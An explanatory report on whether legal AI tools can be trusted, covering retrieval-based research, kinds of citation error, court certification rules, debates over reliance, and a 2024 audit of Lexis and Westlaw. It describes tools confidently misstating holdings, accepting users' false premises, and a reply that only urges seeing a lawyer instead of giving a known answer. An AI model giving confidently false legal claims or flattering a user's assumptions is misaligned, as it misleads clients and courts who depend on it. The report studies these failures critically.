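# Can AI legal tools be trusted with high-stakes legal work? Errors, verification and accountability

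## How legal AI tools work and how they go wrong

A legal AI tool is software that uses a language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text, for legal research, drafting or document review. Legal publishers and start-ups make some of these tools and connect them to collections of cases and statutes. Others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that lawyers use for legal work. The tools became notorious in 2023, when a federal court in New York sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. Lawyers have kept adopting them since, but still disagree about how far anyone can rely on the output when a client's money, home or liberty depends on it. The disagreement is largely about how often the tools make errors, whether checking catches them, whether checking uses up the time saved, and who is responsible for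 the errors that remain.

### What lawyers use the tools for

Legal research means, above all, finding precedent: earlier court decisions that bind the court now hearing a case, or that may persuade it. Drafting covers court filings, letters and contracts. Document review means reading a large set of documents for the few that matter, such as the emails that one side in a lawsuit must hand over to the other, or the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) gives a sense of the mix. Among the legal professionals in its survey who already used generative AI, 80% used it for research, 74% for document review, 59% for drafting briefs or memos and 49% for drafting contracts. (Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw, one of the main legal research databases, and an AI assistant called CoCounsel.)

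Most surveys now find that a majority of lawyers use AI. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) put the share of Texas attorneys using it at 62%, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT, the most popular tool, and 30% used Westlaw or CoCounsel. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reported a higher share, 83%, from a survey answered by more than 700 lawyers. The two results probably differ partly because of who chose to reply. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reported that in 2025, all 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that gave details of their technology had AI tools made for lawyers, though not every attorney at those firms used them.

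People who represent themselves in court use AI too. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of federal civil cases, looked for the stylistic marks of AI drafting in their complaints. It flagged 13.9% of those written without a court form since generative AI became widespread, after subtracting the share that the same method flagged in older complaints. This is an estimate, because style is only a rough guide to who wrote something. These litigants are also the users least able to check a tool's output, since few have access to a commercial legal database.

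### One research query, step by step

Legal research tools typically use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and the model then writes an answer from the results. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) includes a test question that illustrates this process. A party has missed the deadline for a bankruptcy appeal under Bankruptcy Rule 8002, and the user asks whether that deadline is "jurisdictional", meaning that the court has no power to hear a late appeal and must dismiss it. An earlier audit found that commercial research tools had overstated the law on similar questions.

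Errors can start with the question, for example when the user doesn't name a circuit (one of the federal appeals courts whose rulings bind the lower courts beneath them) and the answer may depend on which circuit it is. A careful system would prompt the user for the circuit. One that doesn't will search the law of every circuit at once and may answer with the law of the wrong one.

The software then searches the collection for text that shares words with the question, is close to it in meaning, or both, and ranks the results. Rule 8002 is bound to rank high because the question names it. The statute and the circuit decisions that settle whether the deadline is jurisdictional may rank much lower because they use different words, or they may be missing from the collection.

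The system passes a few top-ranked passages to the model without the rest of the documents they came from. An extract from a dissent looks much like one from the majority opinion, and the text of a case doesn't change when it is overruled. Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a service that shows how later courts have treated it. A retrieval system offers the same protection only if its designers store the court, date and later treatment alongside the text, as Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend.

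The model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages, and it can claim more than they support. For example, Rule 8002 sets a deadline for appeals, but its text alone does not establish that a late appeal is jurisdictionally barred. A model can easily make that claim based on the deadline. Better search does not prevent this error, because a system can find the right source and still overstate it.

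Finally, the tool attaches a working link to Rule 8002, which plainly concerns bankruptcy appeals. A lawyer in a hurry who sees the right rule on the screen may stop checking. The citation is misgrounded, meaning that it cites a real source for something the source does not establish or govern, and the working link makes it more convincing.

A chatbot that answers without searching writes a citation the way it writes any other sentence, by generating plausible text. This can produce fabricated authority, meaning a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Retrieval reduces wrong answers by giving the model real documents to cite, but the audits reviewed by Taranukhin and Shwartz found that it does not eliminate them.

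### What changes with agents

An agent runs this cycle many times on its own. It searches, reads the results, decides what to search for next, and can open and edit a brief or a contract. The Thomson Reuters Institute gives the example of a system that researches regulations, drafts a document, checks it for pitfalls and revises it, all without step-by-step human guidance. Across all the professions in its survey, only 15% of organisations used agents at the start of 2026, while another 53% were planning to or considering it.

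In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built an agent that checks the citations in a legal brief. The agent finds the citations in an excerpt, looks them up, and keeps written notes on the evidence, which it updates after each action before choosing the next. With GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, it took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

An agent that works in several steps can make up for a poor first search with a second one, but it can also carry an early misreading into every later step. At the end, the lawyer faces a finished draft containing dozens of small decisions, whereas a research tool would have given a single answer and its source. One American law-firm attorney told the Thomson Reuters researchers that agents take away "oversight a step too far".

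### The kinds of error

Researchers call a model output a hallucination if it is false or if it claims support from a source that does not give it. These errors vary widely, and for lawyers the useful way to sort them is by how much work they take to find.

An American case citation has several parts, and any of them can be wrong. A citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, for example, might include "995 F.2d 348, 352–53", which refers to volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series, at page 348. Pages 352–53 are the pincite, the exact place where the support should be. The court and year follow in parentheses, here the Second Circuit and 1993.

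The crudest error is citing a case that does not exist. In a 2025 federal case in Nevada, a self-represented plaintiff did this with "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". A slightly subtler error is giving a real citation the wrong case name. In the Grand Jury Subpoenas example above, from Liu and colleagues, 995 F.2d 348 is the citation for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Anyone with access to a legal database can catch either error by looking up the citation.

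Other errors come to light only when someone opens the decision. One is a wrong pincite, the page reference for the supporting passage. Liu and colleagues created an example by changing a reference to page 514 of an opinion to page 511. Judges use pincites to find the support in a long opinion, and one federal court in Ohio has warned that it will disregard case citations that lack one. Another such error is a misquotation, which puts words between quotation marks that the source does not contain. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* on the inherent power of courts to police themselves, but the quoted words appear nowhere in the decision. *Chambers* is a leading case on that power and the gist was right, so a reader who knows the case is the most likely to miss the false quotation.

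A misstated holding takes longer to find than a made-up case, because someone has to read and understand the opinion. A defence lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* to support the claim that a plaintiff who complains of embarrassing statements must show their precise defamatory content and origin. The case exists and the citation is correct, but the opinion contains nothing on the point.

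Reading the source carefully may not reveal that an answer relies on outdated law or law from the wrong jurisdiction, because the source can support the claim without governing the dispute. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a California trial court's order offered as controlling law in a housing dispute in British Columbia. For outdated law, they ask whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still controls constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions. An answer that describes the test accurately but says it still controls is wrong, because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs*. A citator, which tracks how later decisions have treated a case, would show that *Casey* was overruled.

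Some errors begin when a user's question contains a false premise and the model accepts it. Asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, a model may give a plausible reason, such as that she wanted to leave marriage policy to the states, even though she joined the majority. This error is more worrying than the example suggests, because a lawyer researching a case usually has a theory of it already, and a tool that accepts whatever the question assumes will tend to return that theory with citations attached.

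The last kind of error is omission, where the output leaves out a controlling authority, a clause or a fact. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a New York judge who said a major problem with AI-generated filings is that they ignore controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court. A brief can have this problem even if every case it cites is real and correctly quoted.

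Williams, who works at that court, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is present in the text, so a checker can compare it with the record. Nothing in the output points to an omission, and Williams argues that the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. He is right that a lawyer can verify every line of a document without learning what it should have included, but he slightly overstates the practical difficulty. Using a citator or running a fresh search on the main issue takes less work than starting over, and opposing counsel has every reason to look for omissions.

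Omissions can be counted when lawyers review a fixed set of documents, using two measures called recall and precision. Recall is the share of the relevant items that a tool finds, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are relevant. Suppose a lawsuit involves 10,000 emails, of which 500 are relevant, and a tool flags 600, of which 400 are relevant. Its recall is 400 out of 500, or 80%, and its precision is 400 out of 600, or 67%. The lawyers read 200 irrelevant emails and miss 100 relevant ones. Software that sorts documents this way for disclosure in a lawsuit is called technology-assisted review (TAR). Because the set is fixed, lawyers can read a random sample of the unflagged emails to estimate what the software missed. Williams stresses that a generated brief has no such total to measure against, since no list exists of everything it should contain. Contract review falls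 somewhere between, because recall suits a search for every clause of a given type in 300 contracts much better than it suits a memo on the risks.

### The appeal deadline

An error can belong to more than one of these kinds. In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, a single omission turns a real citation into bad advice. A person has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, and the court entered judgment on May 1, 2026. The question is whether the person has 30 days to appeal.

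The tool's answer is yes, based on a limit of 30 days from judgment under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule does set a 30-day limit, but the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a party is the United States or a federal agency. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency, so the correct period is 60 days.

Taranukhin and Shwartz run this answer through a series of checks, then do the same with an almost identical answer to a user who lost to a private company.

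| Check | Opponent is the Department of Veterans Affairs | Opponent is a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited rule exist? | Pass | Pass |
| Does it concern the subject of the question? | Pass | Pass |
| Does it support the sentence that cites it? | In part | Pass |
| Does it support the advice on these facts? | Fail | Pass |
| Was an unqualified "yes" the right kind of reply? | Fail | Pass |

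The citation and the advice are the same in both columns, and only the opponent differs. A citation checker that confirms that the rule exists and concerns appeal deadlines would return the same result for both.

The tool's answer doesn't reveal the omission, but a lawyer who opened the source it cites would have had a fair chance of catching it. In the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026), a federal appeals court's copy of the rule, the sentence setting the 30-day limit lists exceptions, starting with Rule 4(a)(1)(B).

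The mistake here happens to be a cautious one. Thirty days from May 1 is Sunday, May 31, so the rule for counting time moves the deadline to Monday, June 1. Sixty days from May 1 is June 30. Someone who files by June 1 is in time either way, but someone who first asks in mid-June and reads that the period was 30 days may give up with two weeks left. The opposite mistake, telling someone who lost to a private company that they have 60 days, could make them miss the deadline to appeal.

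Refusing to answer would not have been much better. Taranukhin and Shwartz also fail a reply that only recommends consulting a lawyer, because although it gives no false deadline, it withholds a distinction the tool could have stated. The answer they recommend gives the ordinary 30 days, explains that the period is 60 days when a federal agency is a party, and tells the user to confirm the parties and count the days under the rules. It omits Rule 4(a)(4), under which certain timely motions, such as one for a new trial, make the appeal period run from the court's ruling on the motion.

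Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all of these answers by hand, three for each of six questions, and tested no commercial tool. The example therefore shows that such an error can pass the usual checks, but not how often tools make it.

### What a signature certifies

When an error of this sort reaches a court, someone has usually signed the filing that contains it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in full in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, requires a signature on every pleading and written motion. The signer must be an attorney of record, the lawyer who answers to the court for the filing, or the party in person if the party has no lawyer. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it serves no improper purpose, that existing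 law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law supports its legal contentions, and that its factual claims and denials have a proper basis in evidence. An honest mistake after real checking need not breach this standard. The text makes no exception for work that software produced. Williams reads certification as the lawyer's acceptance of personal responsibility for the result, not a claim that relying on the tool was right. Rule 11 does not cover every use lawyers make of AI. It does not apply to discovery, the stage where the two sides exchange documents, and it covers a contract or a memo on a company's risks only if someone presents the document to a federal court.

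## Three views on relying on legal AI

Whoever signs a filing is responsible for it, but that does not settle how far they should have relied on software to help write it. Bar associations and most courts hold that lawyers may use AI tools if a lawyer checks the output and answers for it. Tool makers, researchers who write benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and some practitioners prefer to compare the tools with lawyers, who also make mistakes. They think a tool that measurably does as well as a lawyer on some task deserves about as much reliance on that task. Sceptical scholars think lawyers should not rely on the tools for high-stakes work yet, because nobody has the evidence that careful reliance requires.

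In practice the positions overlap. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, many vendors have adopted the motto "trust but verify", which, much like the courts' approach, leaves the checking to the lawyer.

### Check the output and answer for it

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model ethics rules most US states have adapted, set out the standard version of this view in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024). A lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", if necessary by drawing on other people's expertise, and must verify what it produces. How much verification is enough depends on the tool and the task. Williams points to a passage that allows less verification when earlier testing gives the lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

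Suppose a lawyer has checked a tool's summaries of fifty leases against the leases and found no mistakes. Under that passage, the lawyer can probably check the next fifty summaries less closely. The same test would not justify a light check of an appeal brief drafted with the same tool, because the opinion ties the amount of checking to the task.

New York's version is Part 161 of the state's court rules, which took effect on June 1, 2026 and covers civil and criminal cases throughout the state system. A notice to lawyers from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) described it as requiring careful review of AI-assisted filings. The order itself, the New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), is weaker. Its policy section provides only that courts should not prohibit the use of AI in preparing papers or require lawyers or parties to disclose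 it, since their existing duties apply to every filing.

The duty to review is in an appendix, as a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated or fictitious material. Signing the paper certifies that they did so, and the court can sanction them if they did not. Where the judge has not adopted it, a signature still certifies, under the state's general signing rule, that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument.

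The model rule's certification is narrow. A brief could meet it while citing a real case for something the case does not hold, or while leaving out the controlling decision, because neither error involves anything fictitious. The lawyer would answer for those errors under the older duties, if at all.

Outside the United States, the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) requires more. Lawyers and people representing themselves in that Australian state may use generative AI to write submissions. They must then verify, in the body of the submission, that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant to the proceedings, and do the same for references to the evidence. Checking relevance as well as existence should expose many misgrounded citations, but not omissions.

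The author cannot do this verification solely with a generative AI tool. The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) added the word "solely" shortly before the rule took effect, and without that word lawyers could not have used AI citation checkers for it. The same rule bars generative AI from producing the content of affidavits and witness statements, because these should reflect a person's own knowledge. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* extended the whole scheme to the state's lower courts from January 2026.

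Courts that agree on the lawyer's responsibility still disagree about disclosing AI use. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires lawyers to disclose on a brief's first page that they used generative AI to prepare it. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also asks which tool they used and for which passages. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* discusses a bill, A.8546, that would require an affidavit about AI use with court filings. That requirement is the opposite of Part 161's policy. New York's court advisory committee on AI had rejected both a ban and a disclosure requirement. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) quotes the committee's preference for a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper".

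The best arguments against disclosing AI use come from England and Wales, in the Civil Justice Council's consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). The Council, which advises on civil procedure, expects AI to become so common in legal software that it will be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it. It also worries that naming the tool in a filing could seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the tool. It therefore proposes no new rule for pleadings and written arguments, provided the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. Trial witness statements would need a declaration that AI did not generate their content. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) reported that the final version was not due until later in 2026.

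This approach appeals mainly because courts do not have to know anything about the software. A rule approving particular tools would be out of date within months, but a rule making lawyers answer for their filings works whether a chatbot, an AI agent or a junior colleague made the mistake. Holding the lawyer responsible also gives the court someone to hold to account. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 English case quoted by the Civil Justice Council, Dame Victoria Sharp wrote that courts must be able to "rely without question on the integrity of those who appear before" them.

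This approach works only if competent lawyers can find the errors by checking and the prospect of sanctions makes them actually check. The ABA's allowance for earlier testing also depends on lawyers being able to tell when a tool is reliable enough to need less checking.

### Compare the tool with the lawyer

People who would base reliance on a tool's measured performance start from how lawyers work now. Associates miss cases, and partners do not reread every decision behind an experienced associate's memo. They check the parts that matter most and rely on what they know of the associate for the rest. If a tool does as well as the associate on a given task, it is hard to see why partners should check its memo much more closely.

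For many people, the alternative to the tool is no lawyer at all. Williams cites a 2022 finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. At a hearing held by New York's state bar, vendors asked whether it was "ethical not to use" the tools. In 2024, the bar's AI task force had already raised the possibility of a duty to use AI.

LLRX adds that the error rates people quote from a well-known 2024 audit of commercial research tools no longer describe the products. The article acknowledges that the tools still hallucinate, but suggests that, in practice, "99.9% might work out enough for most use cases".

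That figure is hypothetical. If 99.9% of a tool's citations were sound and its errors were independent, about 3% of briefs with 30 citations would contain at least one bad one. A firm that filed 1,000 such briefs would file about 30 with a bad citation, unless someone caught the errors first. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the firm's lawyers make comparable mistakes without the tool, and on whether a bad citation from the tool does the same damage as a lawyer's typical mistake.

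Few studies make this comparison directly. For the New York hearing, the general counsel of a legal aid organisation had to use data from medicine instead. In one study that Williams describes, law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to answers written by other law professors. But they were judging which answer was better for students, and nobody scored the answers for correctness.

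### The precedent of technology-assisted review

The best argument for measurement is that American courts have already accepted it for technology-assisted review (TAR), software that sorts documents for disclosure in a lawsuit. Lawyers used to regard TAR as a cheap and inferior substitute for having people read every document. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) tested that belief with data from a 2009 exercise run by the Text Retrieval Conference, which a US government standards agency sponsors.

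Two teams in the exercise used software to sort the documents, and people read only 1.9% of them on average. Grossman and Cormack estimated how well the official assessors, who were law students and professional review lawyers, would have done if they had read the whole collection. The two teams did better on recall and precision taken together. One of the teams came from the University of Waterloo, where Cormack is a professor. He and Grossman cautioned that technology-assisted review processes vary in quality.

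Human reviewers were a weaker standard than lawyers had assumed. Grossman and Cormack discuss a study by Ellen Voorhees in which three people judged the same documents for relevance. For each pair, Voorhees divided the number of documents that both had marked relevant by the number that at least one had marked. The result ranged from 42% to 49%, so even careful reviewers agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either considered relevant. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was about the best any system could achieve in practice. That is consistent with the measured overlap. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents and 65 are the same, they have marked 135 different documents between them, and 65 out of 135 is 48%.

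The first American court approval came the next year, from a magistrate judge in New York, Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*. Five women had sued an advertising group for sex discrimination, and the company's US subsidiary had about three million emails to search. The procedure it proposed went roughly like this:

1. Senior lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection and marked each one relevant or not. They added several thousand more from keyword searches.
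2. The software learned from those decisions and gave every email a score from 0 to 100.
3. In each of seven rounds, the lawyers would read at least 500 further emails to see whether the software was still turning up new relevant ones.
4. At the end they would read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had rejected.

The other side would see every email the lawyers read along the way, including the irrelevant ones, unless it was legally privileged.

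The sample size of 2,399 matches the usual formula. Estimating a share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02², or 2,401 documents, and correcting for a collection of three million reduces that to 2,399.

The last step makes recall measurable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the process finds 100,000 relevant emails and rejects 2.8 million, and that 24 of the 2,399 rejected emails in the sample turn out to be relevant. That is 1%, and 1% of 2.8 million is 28,000 missed emails. Estimated recall is then 100,000 out of 128,000, or 78%, though with sampling error the true figure could be between about 72% and 86%.

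The company first wanted to stop after producing the 40,000 highest-scoring emails, at a cost of about $200,000. Peck called that a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew what the rest contained. The plaintiffs objected that the procedure set no standard for the final sample to meet. Peck thought it was too early to set one, because a single highly relevant email among the rejected emails might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter.

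So Peck approved a procedure that would produce a measurement, and he did so because research showed that such procedures beat the alternatives, not because the software had reached some level of recall in this case. He also relied on the parties' agreement to use the software, the number of emails, the cost and the openness of the process. He called manual review's reputation as the gold standard "a myth", citing Grossman and Cormack and a 2010 study by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot, in which two computer systems were at least as accurate as people who reviewed the documents a second time. Keyword searching, the other alternative, was usually not very effective either. Peck's example was an experiment David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985, in which experienced searchers using keywords and other methods thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents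 but had found about 20%. The goal, he told the parties, was a method "significantly better than the alternatives without nearly as much cost". A district judge upheld his orders two months later, as *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* recounts, and an English court accepted TAR in 2016.

Document review with newer AI tools already follows this model in England. The Civil Justice Council says that people test and validate the tool at the start but need not take part in the final sort. It knows of no dispute over this practice that a court has had to resolve, though it admits its evidence is anecdotal.

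### Why a brief is harder to measure than a pile of emails

Williams regards TAR as the one area of legal technology with adequate evidence behind it, which he attributes to the nature of the task. The software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can work out the right answers for a sample at a reasonable cost, and the standard the software has to meet is a rate, so a court can judge it by its measured rate.

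He argues that text written by generative AI lacks all three. A brief is a one-off, with no fixed set to sample. Checking its research can take as long as redoing it. An error rate is also often the wrong standard for a filing, because citing one nonexistent case is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant emails. Peck's opinion supports this distinction. He observed that no lawyer with three million emails could honestly certify that a production was complete, and that the rules for discovery responses do not require it. A lawyer who signs a brief, however, certifies its contentions.

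The point about the standard is convincing, but Williams's claim that statistical methods "do not apply" to generated documents goes too far. Every exam essay is also unique, yet examiners learn something about a student by marking twenty of them. Lawyers can likewise learn about a tool from a benchmark, which tests it on many research questions they have already answered and measures how many it gets right. Neither a benchmark score nor a lawyer's track record can show with certainty whether the next brief will be correct.

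Williams wants more benchmarks, and his main objection to the current ones is that each covers only a few products and tasks at one point in time. A score helps a lawyer only if the matter resembles the test in its task, size and documents. The dispute is therefore partly one of degree, since searching for one type of clause is much closer to TAR than writing an appeal brief is.

### Not yet for high-stakes work

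Williams also makes the fullest version of the sceptical case, which rests on the idea of appropriate reliance from research on how people use automated systems. Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

For example, suppose a tool gives a lawyer 100 answers, of which 90 are right. The lawyer accepts 88 of the right ones and catches 4 of the 10 wrong ones. The first rate is 98% and the second is 40%, and six errors get through. If the next version makes only five errors in 100 answers, but the lawyer has come to trust it and catches none of them, five errors get through. The lawyer's clients are barely better off even though the tool's error rate has halved.

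Williams argues that to rely on a tool appropriately, a lawyer needs to know how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice a failure before it does harm. Ten invented cases that any database search would expose may do less damage than one wrong appeal deadline. He finds that studies of legal AI have measured how often particular tools fail at single points in time, but not how serious or detectable the failures are. This is slightly overstated, since Liu and colleagues tested how well software detects different kinds of citation error, which is different from how often practising lawyers notice them.

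Without this evidence, the ABA's standard is hard to follow, because lawyers are supposed to check in proportion to the tool and the task, and they cannot do that when nobody has measured the risk. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. She then uses a product tuned to one state's law to draft filings in another state. In both cases her good experience may be a poor guide, and she may not realise that the task has changed. The product can change too, because companies update the underlying model without changing the product's name.

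Williams gives a lawyer five choices when full checking would take a lot of time. She can turn down the task, do it without the tool, or split it up and give the tool only the parts where its performance is known and the output is easy to check. She can use the tool for everything and check everything, even if that means redoing the work. Or she can check what she can, accept the remaining risk and sign. Checking everything may use up whatever time the tool saved, a problem called the "verification-value paradox".

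Williams concludes that, until researchers produce the missing evidence, "the duties remain in force but the means of discharging them do not". He does not call for a ban, but it would be easy to argue from his conclusion that the tools should be kept out of high-stakes work. A lawyer who signs after a partial check exposes the client to a risk of unknown size, which is easier to defend for a routine letter than for an appeal against eviction.

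Much of his paper describes what legal institutions do instead of gathering evidence. He studied the rules, bar reports, ethics guidance and training materials that apply in New York, and repeatedly found the same substitutes. One is the written policy. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one still filed documents containing hallucinations. The court ordered that lawyer to attend AI training, which Williams regards as another substitute. Trainers tell lawyers to learn what the tools can and cannot do, but neither trainers nor outside specialists have a body of evidence to draw on.

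Some firms privately try a tool on a handful of documents and adopt it if the results look good. These trials are weaker evidence than they seem. A tool that gets one document in twenty wrong will pass a ten-document trial without an error about 60% of the time. Firms rarely repeat the trials or share the results, so the next firm starts from nothing.

The New York state bar's AI ethics committee acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were not available, but still told lawyers to vet AI tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security." The bar has also advised legal aid groups, which have less money and technical help than almost anyone else in the profession, to define their own measures of success, including error rates. The state court system has told its own judges and staff that general-purpose AI tools are not suitable for legal writing and research, a stricter policy than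 the one it applies to the lawyers who appear before them.

### The best reply to the sceptics

Williams himself begins to answer this by observing that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it. A lawyer who opens every cited case and reads the relevant pages does not need to know how often the tool invents or misstates cases. If this reply is right, the missing evidence matters when a lawyer does not want to check everything, or when the tool has left something out, which a fresh search only partly remedies.

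One can also reply that lawyers have never had this kind of evidence about each other. Firms do not usually measure how often their second-year associates miss a controlling decision, and the searchers in the 1985 experiment did not know they were missing four out of five relevant documents. If unmeasured error were enough to rule out a tool, it would also rule out much of ordinary legal practice.

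A sceptic can answer that supervisors know from long experience how junior lawyers go wrong. Juniors also tend to hesitate when a task is beyond them. A representative of pro bono organisations told the New York bar that AI tools, by contrast, are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable. If that is right, a tool would be less safe than an associate with the same error rate, because a reviewer would be more likely to miss the tool's errors.

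Williams makes a strong case against relying on light checking after a few good experiences with a tool. His case is much weaker against a lawyer who checks every source and searches again for anything missing, provided lawyers really do this when a deadline is close. The reply offers little to people who represent themselves, since they often cannot do that checking.

### Where the views part

Four questions divide the three positions, and evidence bears on all of them:

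1. **How often do the tools make errors?** The case for comparing tools with lawyers depends on this most directly. It needs current error rates for the particular task, and some idea of how lawyers do on the same task.
2. **Does checking catch the errors?** Bar associations and courts have staked the most on the answer. If lawyers routinely miss misstated holdings and omitted cases, a signature establishes who is to blame but does little to protect the client.
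3. **Does checking use up the time saved?** If a proper check takes as long as the original work, lawyers have little reason to use the tool, and those who use it anyway will be tempted to cut the check short.
4. **Who answers for the errors that remain?** All sides accept that whoever signs a filing answers to the court for it. That leaves open who pays when a client loses money, whether the tool maker bears any share of the loss, and what happens when the error is in a contract that no court ever sees.

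## How often legal research answers are wrong

Published error rates for AI legal research range from about 1% to well over 50%. Much of that variation comes from what researchers counted. Some counted single unsupported statements, while others counted answers with at least one such statement, invented cases, or answers that omit something a lawyer would need. Researchers also tested different systems, from commercial products to models with no legal database. The most quoted figures describe software from early 2024.

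### The 2024 audit of Lexis and Westlaw

Those figures come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the AI research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research. Both had advertised retrieval as a remedy for hallucination, and one Thomson Reuters executive had said it cut the problem "to nearly zero". To test such claims, the researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before testing the tools, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools got wrong.

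Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam courses. Another 70 depended on a particular place or time, such as an issue on which the federal circuits disagree, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

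The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if any of it was false or misgrounded. They called it incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citation for its main points. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and was accurate on 42%. For comparison, GPT-4, an OpenAI model that the researchers ran without any search, hallucinated on 43%, according to Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*

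Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues reproduce involve real cases that the tools described incorrectly. An answer from Westlaw's tool stated that, under *Robers v. United States*, a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land but omitted that the decision it cited, *Byrd v. State*, had struck that law down.

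The audit counted an answer as correct if what it said was true, even if it did not fully address the question, so the audit barely measured omissions. The grading was harder on long answers, because each extra statement was another chance for the whole answer to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

The makers objected to the audit, and some of their objections were fair. Its first version, from May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only the company's practice guides, instead of the Westlaw tool. But LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, reported that Thomson Reuters had repeatedly refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. When the researchers tested that tool in late May, it hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI, which had hallucinated on about one question in six but given incomplete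 answers to 62%.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, on hundreds of real research questions, showed an accuracy of about 90%. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. The company thought the audit found lower accuracy because it included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

That is plausible. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, and they say their rates do not estimate how often the tools go wrong in everyday use, since only the companies know what lawyers type in. However, the reply included neither the questions nor the grades, so outsiders cannot check the 90% figure, which would still mean that one answer in ten was inaccurate. The researchers' treatment of incomplete answers doesn't explain the gap, because Westlaw's tool was accurate on 56% of questions (42 of every 75) even with those answers left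 out.

LexisNexis said it had never promised perfection, only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", meaning that every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues had already objected that, by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations.

As of late 2026, these rates are out of date. The researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing while the study was still running, and LexisNexis said soon afterwards that a new release dealt with many of the problems they had found. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The finding that it was wrong a third of the time applies to the product as it stood in May 2024, on questions meant to be hard. The audit did establish that retrieval alone had not solved the problem, and later researchers have borrowed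 its method of scoring answers.

### Four AI products against lawyers, 2025

The audit did not have lawyers answer the same questions, so it could not show whether a 17% or 33% rate was worse than ordinary practice. *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, made that comparison. Vals AI collected 200 US research questions with model answers from large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, and later dropped one question because its wording contained an error.

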